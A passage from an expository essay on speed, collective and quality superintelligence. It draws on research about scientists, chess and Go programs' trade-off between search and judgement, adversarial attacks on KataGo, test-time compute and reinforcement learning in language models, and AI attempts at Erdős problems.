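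Sotala thinks an AI could do better than these teams. Human forecasters each had to read much of the same material, and they could share what they learned only as fast as they could write and read. An AI might run several streams of attention, each investigating one part of a question, while another kept track of the whole. Whatever one stream learned would be available to all. It's doubtful whether such an AI would still be a group of minds. Bostrom thought a collective could become so closely integrated that it turned into a single mind, and so a quality superintelligence.

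### Ordinary scientists and exceptional ones

In 1930 the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset wrote that experimental science had progressed largely through the work of mediocre people. The sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole named this claim the Ortega hypothesis and used citations in physics to test it in *The Ortega Hypothesis* (1972). If important discoveries depended on many minor ones, physicists should have cited many little-known colleagues. Instead, they mostly cited a small, prominent group. The Coles suggested that science might advance as quickly with fewer scientists.

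Citations are an imperfect measure of what a discovery depended on. Physicists rarely cite everyone who built their instruments or confirmed a result they now take for granted. Fame also attracts citations. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 5*, one participant argued that scientists have time to read only a limited number of papers and mostly choose ones that others have already cited. He claimed that this explains almost all of the pattern in citations, and quality almost none. He didn't give the data, and the claim seems extreme, but even a weaker effect would make the elite's share of citations larger than its share of the work.

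A better test is what happens when a leading scientist dies while still active. *Superstar Extinction* (2010), by the economists Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, studied 112 such deaths in the life sciences. The collaborators' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5% to 8% and did not recover. The timing of a death usually has little to do with how well a field is going, so the loss probably caused the fall. But *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), by Azoulay and other colleagues, found that scientists who had not worked with the scientist who died then published more in that person's field, and their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited.

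These results suggest that exceptional scientists are valuable to the people around them, but also that others can take over much of their role. Some of those others may also have been exceptional. The studies examined the loss of one star at a time from fields that still had plenty of able people, so they can't show whether a thousand ordinary scientists could manage without any exceptional ones.

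Bostrom's example of a huge collective avoids this problem by including exceptional people. He imagined a planet with a million times Earth's population and our present technology. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, about 700,000 of them would be alive there at once. Such a society would probably make discoveries very quickly, but its success wouldn't show that ordinary minds can replace great ones.

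Europe had fewer than 200 million inhabitants in 1700, and population growth since then has not obviously produced more Newtons. One participant in the reading group reported a fall in advances per scientist and blamed poor organisation, saying that the scientific community can't notice or spread most of what it produces. A physicist thought instead that the easy experiments had run out. He argued that if organisation were the whole problem, reducing science to its size in 1700 should leave progress unchanged, which he found very hard to believe.

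Harder problems reduce the output of both geniuses and ordinary scientists, so we can't use the historical record to work out how many ordinary scientists are worth one genius. The number probably differs between discoveries. Several groups were racing to find the structure of DNA when James Watson and Francis Crick succeeded, and one of the others would probably have found it before long. More people clearly help when everyone knows what to look for, but it's much less clear that they help when the hard part is noticing that there is a question.

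### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom dealt with these differences by distinguishing a mind's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do after building other minds. Speed superintelligence is best suited to long sequences of steps, and collective superintelligence to problems that can be divided or that need many kinds of expertise. Bostrom thought quality superintelligence was in some vague sense the most capable, because it could solve problems that in practice neither of the others could solve directly. But he found no definite ranking, since much depends on how fast or clever the system is, or how many minds it contains.

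Bostrom argued that speed, collective and quality superintelligence have the same indirect reach, because each could eventually develop the technology to create the others. A fast mind that couldn't solve a problem could design a better mind and let it try. By the same reasoning, present-day humanity has the same indirect reach if it eventually builds some kind of superintelligence, though any of the three forms could probably do so much sooner.

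This argument assumes that a weaker mind can itself design a better one. The assumption is false for dogs, which could not build a human mind however fast they thought. It might be true for humans, because they can write down what they learn, run experiments and build machines that search for solutions. But if designing a better mind requires insight that human-level thought can't supply, more speed or more minds would not help.

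Evolution supports the premise, because it produced human minds without understanding anything, by trying variations and keeping those that survived. A process with no insight can therefore produce a better mind, given enough trials and a way to tell which results are better. Vinge observed that humans already solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, because they can test ideas in their heads. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Following the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, Sotala takes this as a sign that fairly limited improvements can make a mind much more capable.

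The comparison with evolution has weaknesses. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals, and survival determined which minds persisted. Someone designing a mind to answer questions beyond any human would need a different test, and might not be able to check those answers. The designer could instead test it on problems with known answers and hope that the ability carries over to harder ones.

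Hardware may be another obstacle. Hutter considered a society of software minds with a fixed amount of computing power and thought it implausible that their intelligence would explode, even if they improved their own algorithms. To get more computers, they would need outsiders to build them or would have to control factories themselves. They would then have to wait for the new computers, however fast they thought.

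## Chess and Go: deeper search against better judgement

Chess and Go programs give the clearest measurements of how far speed can make up for ability. To choose a move, a program examines positions that could arise later and estimates how good each one is. Faster hardware lets it examine more positions, and better judgement makes its estimates more accurate. Programmers can change the two separately, have the programs play thousands of games, and compare the results in Elo points. The scale is arbitrary, but the difference between two players' ratings predicts their average score against each other.

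### Looking ahead

Suppose White can play move A or move B, and Black has two possible replies to each. The program can't follow all four lines to the end of the game, so it scores the four resulting positions with an evaluation function. A simple one counts a pawn as 1 and a queen as 9, and subtracts Black's total from White's.

| White's move | Score after Black's first reply | Score after Black's second reply | Value of the move |
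|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| B | −2 | +9 | −2 |

Move B could lead to the best position for White, but only if Black blunders. Minimax search assumes that Black will choose the reply with the lowest score and White the move with the highest score, so the program plays A. A deeper search repeats this step from the last positions back to the first, taking the lowest score wherever Black is to move and the highest wherever White is.

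The program didn't need all four scores. Once it has found that A is worth +1 and that Black can answer B with −2, the other reply can't make B the better move. Skipping such positions is called alpha-beta pruning, and it doesn't change the value of the best move. The program can skip the most positions when it tries the strongest moves first. A typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, so without pruning each extra ply multiplies the work by about 30. With perfect ordering, the factor falls to about the square root of 30, or 5.5.

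If each further ply multiplies the work by 6, a machine that is s times faster can search

log s / log 6

plies deeper in the same time. A machine 1,000 times faster gains 3.9 plies, just under two moves by each player. One that is a million times faster gains 7.7.

Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, roughly fits this estimate. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) report in *Deep Blue* that it averaged 126 million positions a second in its longer searches, with a peak of 330 million. In three minutes, or about 23 billion positions, it searched every line to an average depth of 12.2 plies, which gives a factor of 7 per ply. But Deep Blue also followed some forcing lines much further, and its builders estimated that this reduced its general depth by two plies. Adding those two plies back gives a factor of 5.4.

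Its builders wanted this uneven search because strong human players also search some lines more deeply than others. An earlier machine, Deep Thought, had lost a correspondence match to the chess master Mike Valvo, who had clearly calculated further ahead than it did. Campbell and colleagues thought that good players could follow some lines further than a uniform search could at any conceivable speed.

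### What extra speed is worth

In the early 1980s, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the chess machine Belle, had versions of it play one another that differed only in search depth. An extra ply added roughly 200 Elo points, with larger gains at shallow depths. If each extra ply takes six times as much work, doubling the speed adds nearly 80 points. Such experiments probably overstate the benefit of deeper search, because both versions judge positions in the same way. The deeper one finds most of what the shallower one finds and more, whereas a different opponent might exploit errors that both share.

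It's hard to tell from chess ratings alone how quickly the returns to speed diminish. Games between stronger opponents end in draws more often, which compresses the differences between their ratings. A program that draws 95% of its games may gain few rating points from doubling its speed simply because it had few bad results left to improve.

The gain also depends on how a program uses its time. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compared two ways of running Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, that took about equally long. In one, it spent 50 milliseconds on each legal move separately, or about 1.5 seconds in all. In the other, its search could divide 1.5 seconds freely among the moves, and its rating was 224 points higher. By Thompson's figures, a program would need to run about seven times faster to make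 up a gap of that size.

Better search methods can outweigh a large loss of speed. According to Fandom's *Deep Blue*, the program Deep Fritz ran on an ordinary personal computer in 2006 and examined only 8 million positions a second, a sixteenth of Deep Blue's average. Yet it searched 17 to 18 plies deep in the middle of the game. This depth isn't strictly comparable with Deep Blue's, because Deep Fritz dropped many unpromising lines that Deep Blue would have searched in full.

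Deep Blue's team spent most of the time between its two matches with Kasparov improving its judgement through work on the evaluation function, which grew from about 6,400 features to more than 8,000. The increase in speed was worth at most half a ply. The 1996 version, which searched 50 to 100 million positions a second, lost 4–2, and the 1997 version won 3½–2½. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, called speed "secondary", though still important. Two six-game matches can't show which change made the difference, and Kasparov may also have played worse in the second.

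### Learning to judge

Deep Blue's features included king safety and whether a piece was trapped. People had to think of each feature and decide how much it should count. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), nobody found successful rules of this kind for Go, so programs had to learn judgement from games.

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned by playing itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces two things: a probability for each move, p, and an expected result, v. A search then uses these to decide which lines to explore, and gives more attention to moves that look promising. Let π be the share of the search that went to each move, and z the final result of the game, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Leaving out a term that keeps the network's numbers small, training reduces

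(z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first part penalises wrong predictions of the game's result. The second penalises move probabilities that differ from those the search produced. After training, the network's estimates before any search are closer to those that previously required one, so speed during training improves its judgement. The next search then starts from these better estimates.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports a 100-game chess match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, with a minute for each move. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, a lead of about 100 Elo points. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, nearly 900 times AlphaZero's 80,000. AlphaZero also gained more than Stockfish from extra thinking time.

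Chess programmers objected that Stockfish had little memory in this match and couldn't save time on easy moves to use on difficult ones. In a longer match that DeepMind published in 2018, AlphaZero stayed ahead even with a tenth of Stockfish's time.

AlphaZero's better judgement let it search far fewer positions than Stockfish, but it did not win with less computation. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads. If each completed three billion clock cycles a second, Stockfish spent fewer than 3,000 cycles on each position. Ruoss and colleagues report that AlphaZero's network has 27.6 million parameters. It applies most of them to every square of the board, so judging one position takes something like a billion multiplications. Four specialised chips did this work. Training took far more computation, with 5,000 chips generating games for four hours before AlphaZero overtook Stockfish.

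### With and without search

Switching off a program's search shows how much of its strength comes from judgement alone. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues did this with AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Ruoss and colleagues made a similar comparison for AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same method.

| Program | Elo without search | Elo with search |
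|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,418 | 2,858 |

The Go ratings are on a different scale from the chess ratings. In the chess tests without search, the network evaluated the position after each legal move, and the program chose the move with the best evaluation. With search, the program ran 400 simulations per move.

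AlphaGo Zero's network alone came within 89 Elo points of the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Search added another 2,130 points, which in theory gives the full program odds of about 200,000 to one against the network alone. A smaller version of the program ran about 4,000 simulations a second. The final network had twice as many layers, so if it ran half as many simulations a second, it ran about 10,000 in its five seconds per move. Going from one position to 10,000 takes about 13 doublings, so each doubling added about 160 points on average. Search therefore still helped a network with excellent judgement, and that judgement may have made search more valuable because less time was wasted on bad moves.

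The chess rows also show roughly how much search a better network can replace. Leela without search was only 52 points weaker than AlphaZero with 400 simulations, so a better network did nearly as much as a search more than ten times as large. Leela evaluated fewer positions but didn't necessarily take less time, because its network may have taken longer over each one.

Ruoss and colleagues trained a network to play chess without search. They took 10 million human games, had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after every legal move, and trained the network to predict these estimates. At each turn, the program played the move with the highest predicted chance of winning. It reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess.

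The network's rating against other programs on Lichess was only 2,299. Its rating against people may have been higher because they resigned lost positions that programs played on, and programs may punish mistakes more reliably. The two groups' ratings may also not be comparable. The version of Stockfish that produced the training data scored 2,713 on the same scale as the network's 2,299, so the network kept much of Stockfish's strength but was about 400 points weaker.

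The program sometimes failed to finish won games. If it could checkmate in three moves or in five, both options looked like certain wins, and it might switch between plans without completing either. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the best moves when all of them seemed to win. The program otherwise played without explicit search, but it was trained on estimates from Stockfish's searches, which would have taken a single processor 8,864 days, or about 24 years. The network compressed much of that search into a form it could apply to a new position at once.

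Chess fortresses show why deeper search can't always replace this kind of judgement. In a fortress, the side with fewer pieces sets up a defence that the opponent can't break. An evaluation function that counts pieces gives the opponent a large advantage, and still does ten or twenty plies later because the count hasn't changed. The search may not prove the draw until it reaches the rule that ends a game after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. If each ply multiplies the number of positions by 6, searching those 100 plies would take about 10^78 positions. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a position where one of Leela's networks recognised a fortress as a draw and found the only move that held it.

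Later networks are also strong without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that one of them, BT4, won all five games against a player rated above 2,100. This is weak evidence of grandmaster strength because, ignoring draws, a program rated only 300 points above that player would have about a 44% chance of winning all five. The network's reputation is based more on the Leela team's own tests.

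The strongest programs still use both judgement and search. After Stockfish lost to AlphaZero, its developers added a small neural network designed to run fast enough for a very deep search. Leela uses a larger network and evaluates fewer positions. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes a rating list from April 2026 on which Stockfish had 3,652 points and Leela 3,444. Somewhat less accurate evaluation of many more positions therefore currently seems to work best, though different hardware could change this.

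### The price of search in training

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) directly measured the trade-off between training and search. He used Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board, because its difficulty is easy to adjust. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 versions of them at different stages of training. Each version played 1,024 games against every other version for the same board size.

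In the range where training helped, each tenfold increase in computation raised a program's rating by about 500 points, until it approached perfect play. A program with twice its opponent's computation won roughly two games in three. Jones noticed that a lottery would give the same result. If each player draws one random number per unit of computation, and the highest number wins, a player with twice as many draws wins two times in three. Perhaps more training gives a program more strategies from which to find the best one, but Jones thought the match could be a coincidence.

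He then varied the search on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 positions per move. Ten times more training computation could replace about 15 times more search, so the full range of search was worth about 200 times more training. But the gains from extra search flattened for any one network, so a poorly trained program could not reach the top of the scale through search alone.

Whether more search or more training takes less compute overall depends on how often people use the program. Suppose training takes as much compute as a million searches. Training ten times as much uses another nine million searches' worth, but saves fourteen-fifteenths of the compute for every search afterwards, so the savings match the extra training after about 9.6 million moves. A developer who needs only a few very good moves should use more search, and one who serves millions of players should train a better network.

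Jones had assumed that search took much less computation than training, so he was surprised at how easily one could replace the other. On reflection, he thought the key difference was that search only has to solve the position on the board, while training has to improve play in all positions. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes similar gains from training in two other games, Connect Four and Pentago, but the amount of search needed to replace a given amount of training could be different elsewhere.

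### People with more time or more help

Human chess is a rougher comparison. In blitz, each player may have five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the usual time. The psychologist Bruce Burns reported in 2004 that blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' ratings. This suggests that strong players differ from weaker ones mainly in what they recognise quickly. But everyone could play much worse in blitz and still finish in the same order, so the result doesn't show that time is unimportant.

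A 1996 study by Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon came closer to measuring the loss. When Kasparov played four to eight strong opponents at once, he performed about 100 rating points below his usual level. He had between a quarter and an eighth of the normal time for each game, so each halving lowered his performance by between 33 and 50 points. Belle lost more than that when its time halved, which fits the idea that a grandmaster relies more on judgement. The comparison is very loose, since Kasparov could think about one game while walking between boards, and his opponents were weaker than the players he usually met.

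In 1999 Kasparov also played a single game against the rest of the world. More than 50,000 people took part over the internet. Each side had 24 hours per move, and the participants chose theirs by vote. Four young players published recommendations, and participants analysed the position together on a public forum. Kasparov won a difficult game after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into any other.

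A typical participant would have had almost no chance against Kasparov, so the group played far better than its average member. The vote probably explains little of this, since a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most voters make. The forum let people divide up the analysis and check one another's variations, and the recommendations gave everyone else good moves to vote for. Participants could also use chess programs, and Kasparov later said he had read the forum, so the game wasn't a clean test of either side's own ability.

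In 2025 more than 143,000 people drew a similar online game against Magnus Carlsen, then the highest-rated player. This does not show that the larger crowd was stronger, because draws are common in high-level chess and the starting position was different. Both games suggest that a large group can make up for much of its members' individual weakness when they can check proposed moves before voting.

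### Teaching a program's judgement

If AlphaZero's strength came only from calculation, people could learn little from it, because they would have to calculate as much themselves. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether some of that strength came from ideas that people could use.

The researchers searched AlphaZero's internal numbers for patterns that went with particular plans in its play. They kept those that contained information missing from human games and that another AI, with no previous knowledge of the idea, could learn from examples. They turned these patterns into chess puzzles for four leading grandmasters. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook near the enemy king. AlphaZero instead moved its queen back to the first row to begin regrouping on the other side of the board.

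After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four grandmasters became better at finding its moves in puzzles based on the same ideas. Their comments suggested they understood the plans and hadn't just memorised them. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero may apply familiar ideas more flexibly than humans do, because it never learned the human rules about which ideas matter in which positions.

Four players are a very small sample, and some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of puzzle. The selection also favoured ideas that someone could learn. The study therefore shows that humans could learn part of AlphaZero's advantage, but not how much of the rest they could learn. Finding the moves also doesn't show that the players would win more games.

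Kasparov's generation had decades to find these ideas and apparently did not, yet their successors could learn some of them from a few examples. Even this limited result is useful for the question of quality, because it suggests that a mind may be able to use an idea it could not have found in practice.

### Superhuman programs that lose to amateurs' tricks

A high average level of play can hide serious gaps. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The program lost even to amateurs, but it won 97% of its games against a version of KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, more than enough to beat any human.

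The attack gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the attacker then surrounds. KataGo doesn't respond to the danger until it's too late to save the ring. Human experts learned the method and, without a computer's help, used it to beat several superhuman programs.

More search helped only a little. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many, it still lost 72% of the games. It misjudged these rings in so many of the positions it examined that searching further often didn't correct the mistake. A single Elo ranking can't describe these results, because KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, amateurs beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

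Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to repair the weakness.

KataGo's developer had already added examples of the rings to its training. The improved program never lost to the original attacker, but Tseng and colleagues trained new ones. One used larger, longer rings and won 56% of its games against KataGo's May 2024 network, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another found an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones needlessly.

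The researchers next trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds, hoping to exhaust the possible attacks. The final defender usually beat all the attackers it had trained against. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of its games when the defender searched 512 positions per move. When the defender searched 65,536 positions per move, the last attacker from the nine rounds still won 42%.

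The third repair was to switch to a different kind of neural network, in case the old design was unsuited to recognising rings. The new network had the same weakness.

People find the variations easy to handle once they understand the basic idea, yet the program, oddly, struggles with them even though it plays Go much better than people do. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that always plays a copy of itself may never encounter a trap that neither copy would set. The researchers' repairs made attacks harder, and a much broader training programme might do better, but thousands of times more search was not enough by itself.

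### Why games are a favourable case

Games make it unusually easy to turn computation into ability. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games against itself in about 40 days. A person who played ten games a day would need nearly 8,000 years. The program could do this because it had the exact rules and could try any move without waiting for results from the real world. A medical researcher can't watch a disease run its course 29 million times in a month, and a simulation of the disease would be only as reliable as the theory behind it. Searching that simulation more deeply might find treatments that work only because of its errors.

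The final position also shows who won. AlphaGo Zero often misjudged positions during training, but the result of each game was always correct, so it had something reliable to learn from. Formal mathematics is similar, because a computer can check a proof. In politics or philosophy, a system could practise for a very long time and mostly learn to agree with whoever judged its answers.

Games also limit what better judgement can achieve. A chess program can find a move that no grandmaster would have considered, but it can't invent a new kind of move or change what counts as winning. Hutter called the world of chess quite rich, but the real world vastly, perhaps unlimitedly, richer. Scientists sometimes make progress by building an instrument or replacing the question they began with, and no amount of search or judgement lets a player do the equivalent in a game. We therefore can't use the exchange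 rates between search and judgement in Hex or chess to estimate how much search it would take to replace that kind of ability.

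## Language models: longer thinking, more attempts or a better model

The designer of a game program can spend computation on search or on training. Someone with a hard question for a language model has a similar choice. They can let the model reason for longer before it answers, have it make many separate attempts, or switch to a larger or better-trained model.

A rule of thumb gives the cost. To produce one token, a model does about two arithmetic operations for each of its parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A model with N parameters that writes T tokens per attempt and makes k attempts therefore uses about

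2 × N × T × k operations

Doubling N, T or k doubles the computation, but the three affect waiting time differently. A model that generates 50 tokens a second takes a little over three minutes to reason for 10,000 tokens. Reasoning for ten times as many tokens takes 33 minutes. Ten attempts run in parallel still take a little over three minutes, given enough hardware. A model ten times larger takes somewhere in between, depending on how many chips it runs on.

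Longer reasoning is closest to speed superintelligence, because it adds steps that can build on one another. More attempts resemble collective superintelligence, and a better model resembles quality superintelligence. All three comparisons are loose. A fast mind does more thinking in each hour, whereas a model that reasons for longer on the same chips answers later. The two are equivalent only under a deadline, when faster chips allow more reasoning. Separate attempts never exchange anything, so they don't divide the work as a good team does. A larger model may score higher just because it remembers more facts. A model that reasons at length also often abandons one approach and starts another, so some of its extra tokens serve as extra attempts.

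### Small models with more time

Charlie Snell and colleagues ran an early, careful comparison in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024). They gave competition mathematics questions to a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and sorted them into five levels of difficulty by how often the model got each one right in 2,048 attempts. The model could then use extra inference compute either to revise its answer several times in a row or to write many candidate solutions, from which a second model, trained to judge individual steps, picked the most promising.

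Revision worked best on easy questions, where the first answer was usually on the right track. Harder questions needed a mixture of revisions and new attempts. When Snell and colleagues chose the method to suit the difficulty, they needed about a quarter of the computation to match the results of picking the best of many attempts.

They also compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, at the same total cost. Such a comparison has to include training, which takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, three times as many as inference. Let the larger model be M times the size of the smaller one, and let both train on P tokens and write W tokens over their working lives. For the same total, the smaller model can write

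M + 3(M − 1)P/W

times as many tokens per question. With M = 14 and W equal to P, that is 53 times as many. If the models write only a hundredth as much as they read in training, it is about 3,900 times as many, and if they write a hundred times as much, only 14.4. As with Jones's Hex programs, the better use of computation depends on how much work the model will do after training.

On easy and moderately difficult questions, the small model with extra time often beat the larger one, especially if the models would have few questions to answer. The larger model did better on the hardest questions, which the small model almost never solved. No way of spending extra computation helped the small model much on these.

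Bradley Brown and colleagues tested the effect of repeated attempts in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). DeepSeek-Coder-V2, an open model, repaired 15.9% of a set of real software faults when given one attempt at each. When given 250 attempts at each, it repaired 56% at least once. The best single-attempt system at the time repaired 43%. The weaker model could overtake it because each fault came with tests that could identify a working repair.

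Most of the mathematics questions in their study had no such tests. With 10,000 attempts, a small Llama model produced at least one right answer for more than 95% of the questions. But majority voting and scoring by a second model stopped picking out more of these right answers after a few hundred attempts. Models from the older Pythia family solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts, so the only data for the coverage formula were zeros.

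Reasoning for longer can also make answers worse. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues built tasks on which models lost accuracy as they reasoned more. In one question, a person has an apple and an orange, with a 61% probability that they are particular varieties, and the model must say how many fruits the person has. The answer is two, but the longer Claude models reasoned, the more likely they were to use the irrelevant probability in their answer. In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. As they reasoned more, they relied less on hours of study and more on less informative details such as sleep and stress. Showing the models a few worked examples largely corrected this.

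These tasks show that a mind can do worse with more time to think, but the researchers designed them to cause errors, so they don't show that longer reasoning usually hurts. A faster mind with this problem would only reach the wrong answer sooner. People can have the same problem when they think too long about an exam question.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Most leading models since late 2024 have had extra training in reasoning. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a problem several times, a verifier marks each final answer right or wrong, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. This greatly raises scores on a single attempt. It's less clear whether the model can now solve problems it couldn't solve before or just needs fewer attempts at those it could.

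The dispute began with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. It measured their coverage on mathematics, programming and questions about images with different numbers of attempts. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts and then went ahead. On one set of quantitative problems, the original version of a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more than the trained version when each had 128 attempts.

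Training can make a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt but reduce the number of problems it solves over many attempts. Suppose an untrained model solves problem A in 2% of its attempts and problem B in 1%. Training raises the rate for A to 60% but lowers the rate for B to zero, because the model rarely solved B during training and so was rarely rewarded for it. The average success rate for one attempt rises from 1.5% to 30%. With 256 attempts, however, the untrained model has a 99% chance of solving A and a 92% chance of solving B, while the trained model is almost certain to solve A but never solves B.

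Lucky guesses could explain some of the untrained models' successes on later attempts, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind them. They found at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school-level questions that an untrained model had solved, and for five of six questions from a much harder competition. They also tested distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one. Distillation raised the share of solved problems at every number of attempts, so a model could gain new abilities from a stronger model but apparently not from training on its own graded answers.

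Several later results are consistent with this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all of them within 64 attempts and was right on 23.5% of single attempts. According to *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning* (2026), other researchers have come close to or passed trained models' scores just by using better sampling methods on untrained models.

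*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026), an individual researcher's preprint on 20 publicly released models, is the most detailed check so far. Yang split each gain in the single-attempt score into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems the starting model had failed in all eight tries. At tight limits, 82% of the change came from finishing in time. On problems where training had helped at a limit of 4,000 tokens, the starting model's success rate rose from 44% to 80% when the limit was raised to 64,000, above the trained model's 68%.

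With generous limits, the trained models were right more often, but newly solved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four test sets. Yang looked at 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and only 3.5% still counted as such after further sampling and reading.

So does reinforcement learning never reach anything new? Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give a mechanical reason why the usual method rarely does. It weights each attempt by

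(r − average r) / (standard deviation of r)

where r is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a tiny constant keeps the divisor above zero. If every attempt in the group fails, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will fail eight attempts in a row 92% of the time. The problems just beyond its abilities are therefore the ones that teach it least.

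Cai and colleagues overcame this with help from a teacher. In each of three rounds, they found problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, showed it worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. The share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the new ideas came from a teacher, the result counts for Yue and colleagues' view of distillation at least as much as it counts against their view of reinforcement learning.

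Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply more directly in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They argue that the falling score at many attempts hides real gains. If a model solves a problem once in eight tries, it is already almost certain to solve it within 256, so further practice on that problem can't raise the 256-attempt score, but it can make the model's answers more uniform and push out other solutions. In one training run, three-quarters of the schedule raised the single-attempt score from 37.3% to 37.7% and lowered the 256-attempt score from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the untrained model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during the run, but more problems went from solved to unsolved. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight tries, the 256-attempt score on difficult tests rose above the untrained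 model's.

Some of those problems may appear newly solvable only by chance. A model that solves a problem in 0.3% of attempts has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so repeating the test without any further training would yield solutions to many such problems. The experiment that changed what the model practised on is better evidence, because chance alone would not give one version of the model an advantage over the others.

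The clearest counterexample comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025). A small Qwen model solved none of the test problems in a family of programming puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning in stages, it solved all of them.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on simple skills lets a model combine them into chains of reasoning it could not produce before. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the chain about once in a million attempts. If training raises accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds 12% of the time. The model could already do each step, but without the training it would almost never have produced the whole solution. Whether we call this greater reliability or a new ability hardly matters to anyone who needs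 the problem solved.

A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a rough consensus that training mostly makes existing successes more frequent but may produce new behaviour near the edge of what a model can do. Nearly all the evidence comes from small open models and fairly short training runs. AlphaZero began with random play and surpassed every human by playing against itself, so reinforcement learning is not inherently limited to what the starting model can do. But AlphaZero got a result to learn from in every game, even a draw, while a language model that fails every attempt at a proof learns nothing about which attempt came closest.

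### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and solving one that is still open has become a popular test of AI. For a long time, outsiders could not tell how much such successes meant, because companies announced them but rarely disclosed their failures or costs. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported in January 2026 that only 1% to 2% of the AI attempts in one database had succeeded, mostly on easier problems.

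In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a famous conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *But Dumbo could already fly?*, an essay in the newsletter The Intrinsic Perspective, objected that this didn't show the new model was better, because OpenAI might simply have searched more, across many problems, until something worked. A mathematician had since got the same result from the publicly available ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, although it is easier to steer a model towards a disproof when you know that one exists. The essay called for controls in which older models are given the same chance.

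Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, provided some in September. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes 68 open conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős problems, chose them from 652 as especially interesting and difficult. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It had one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and worked without human help or internet access.

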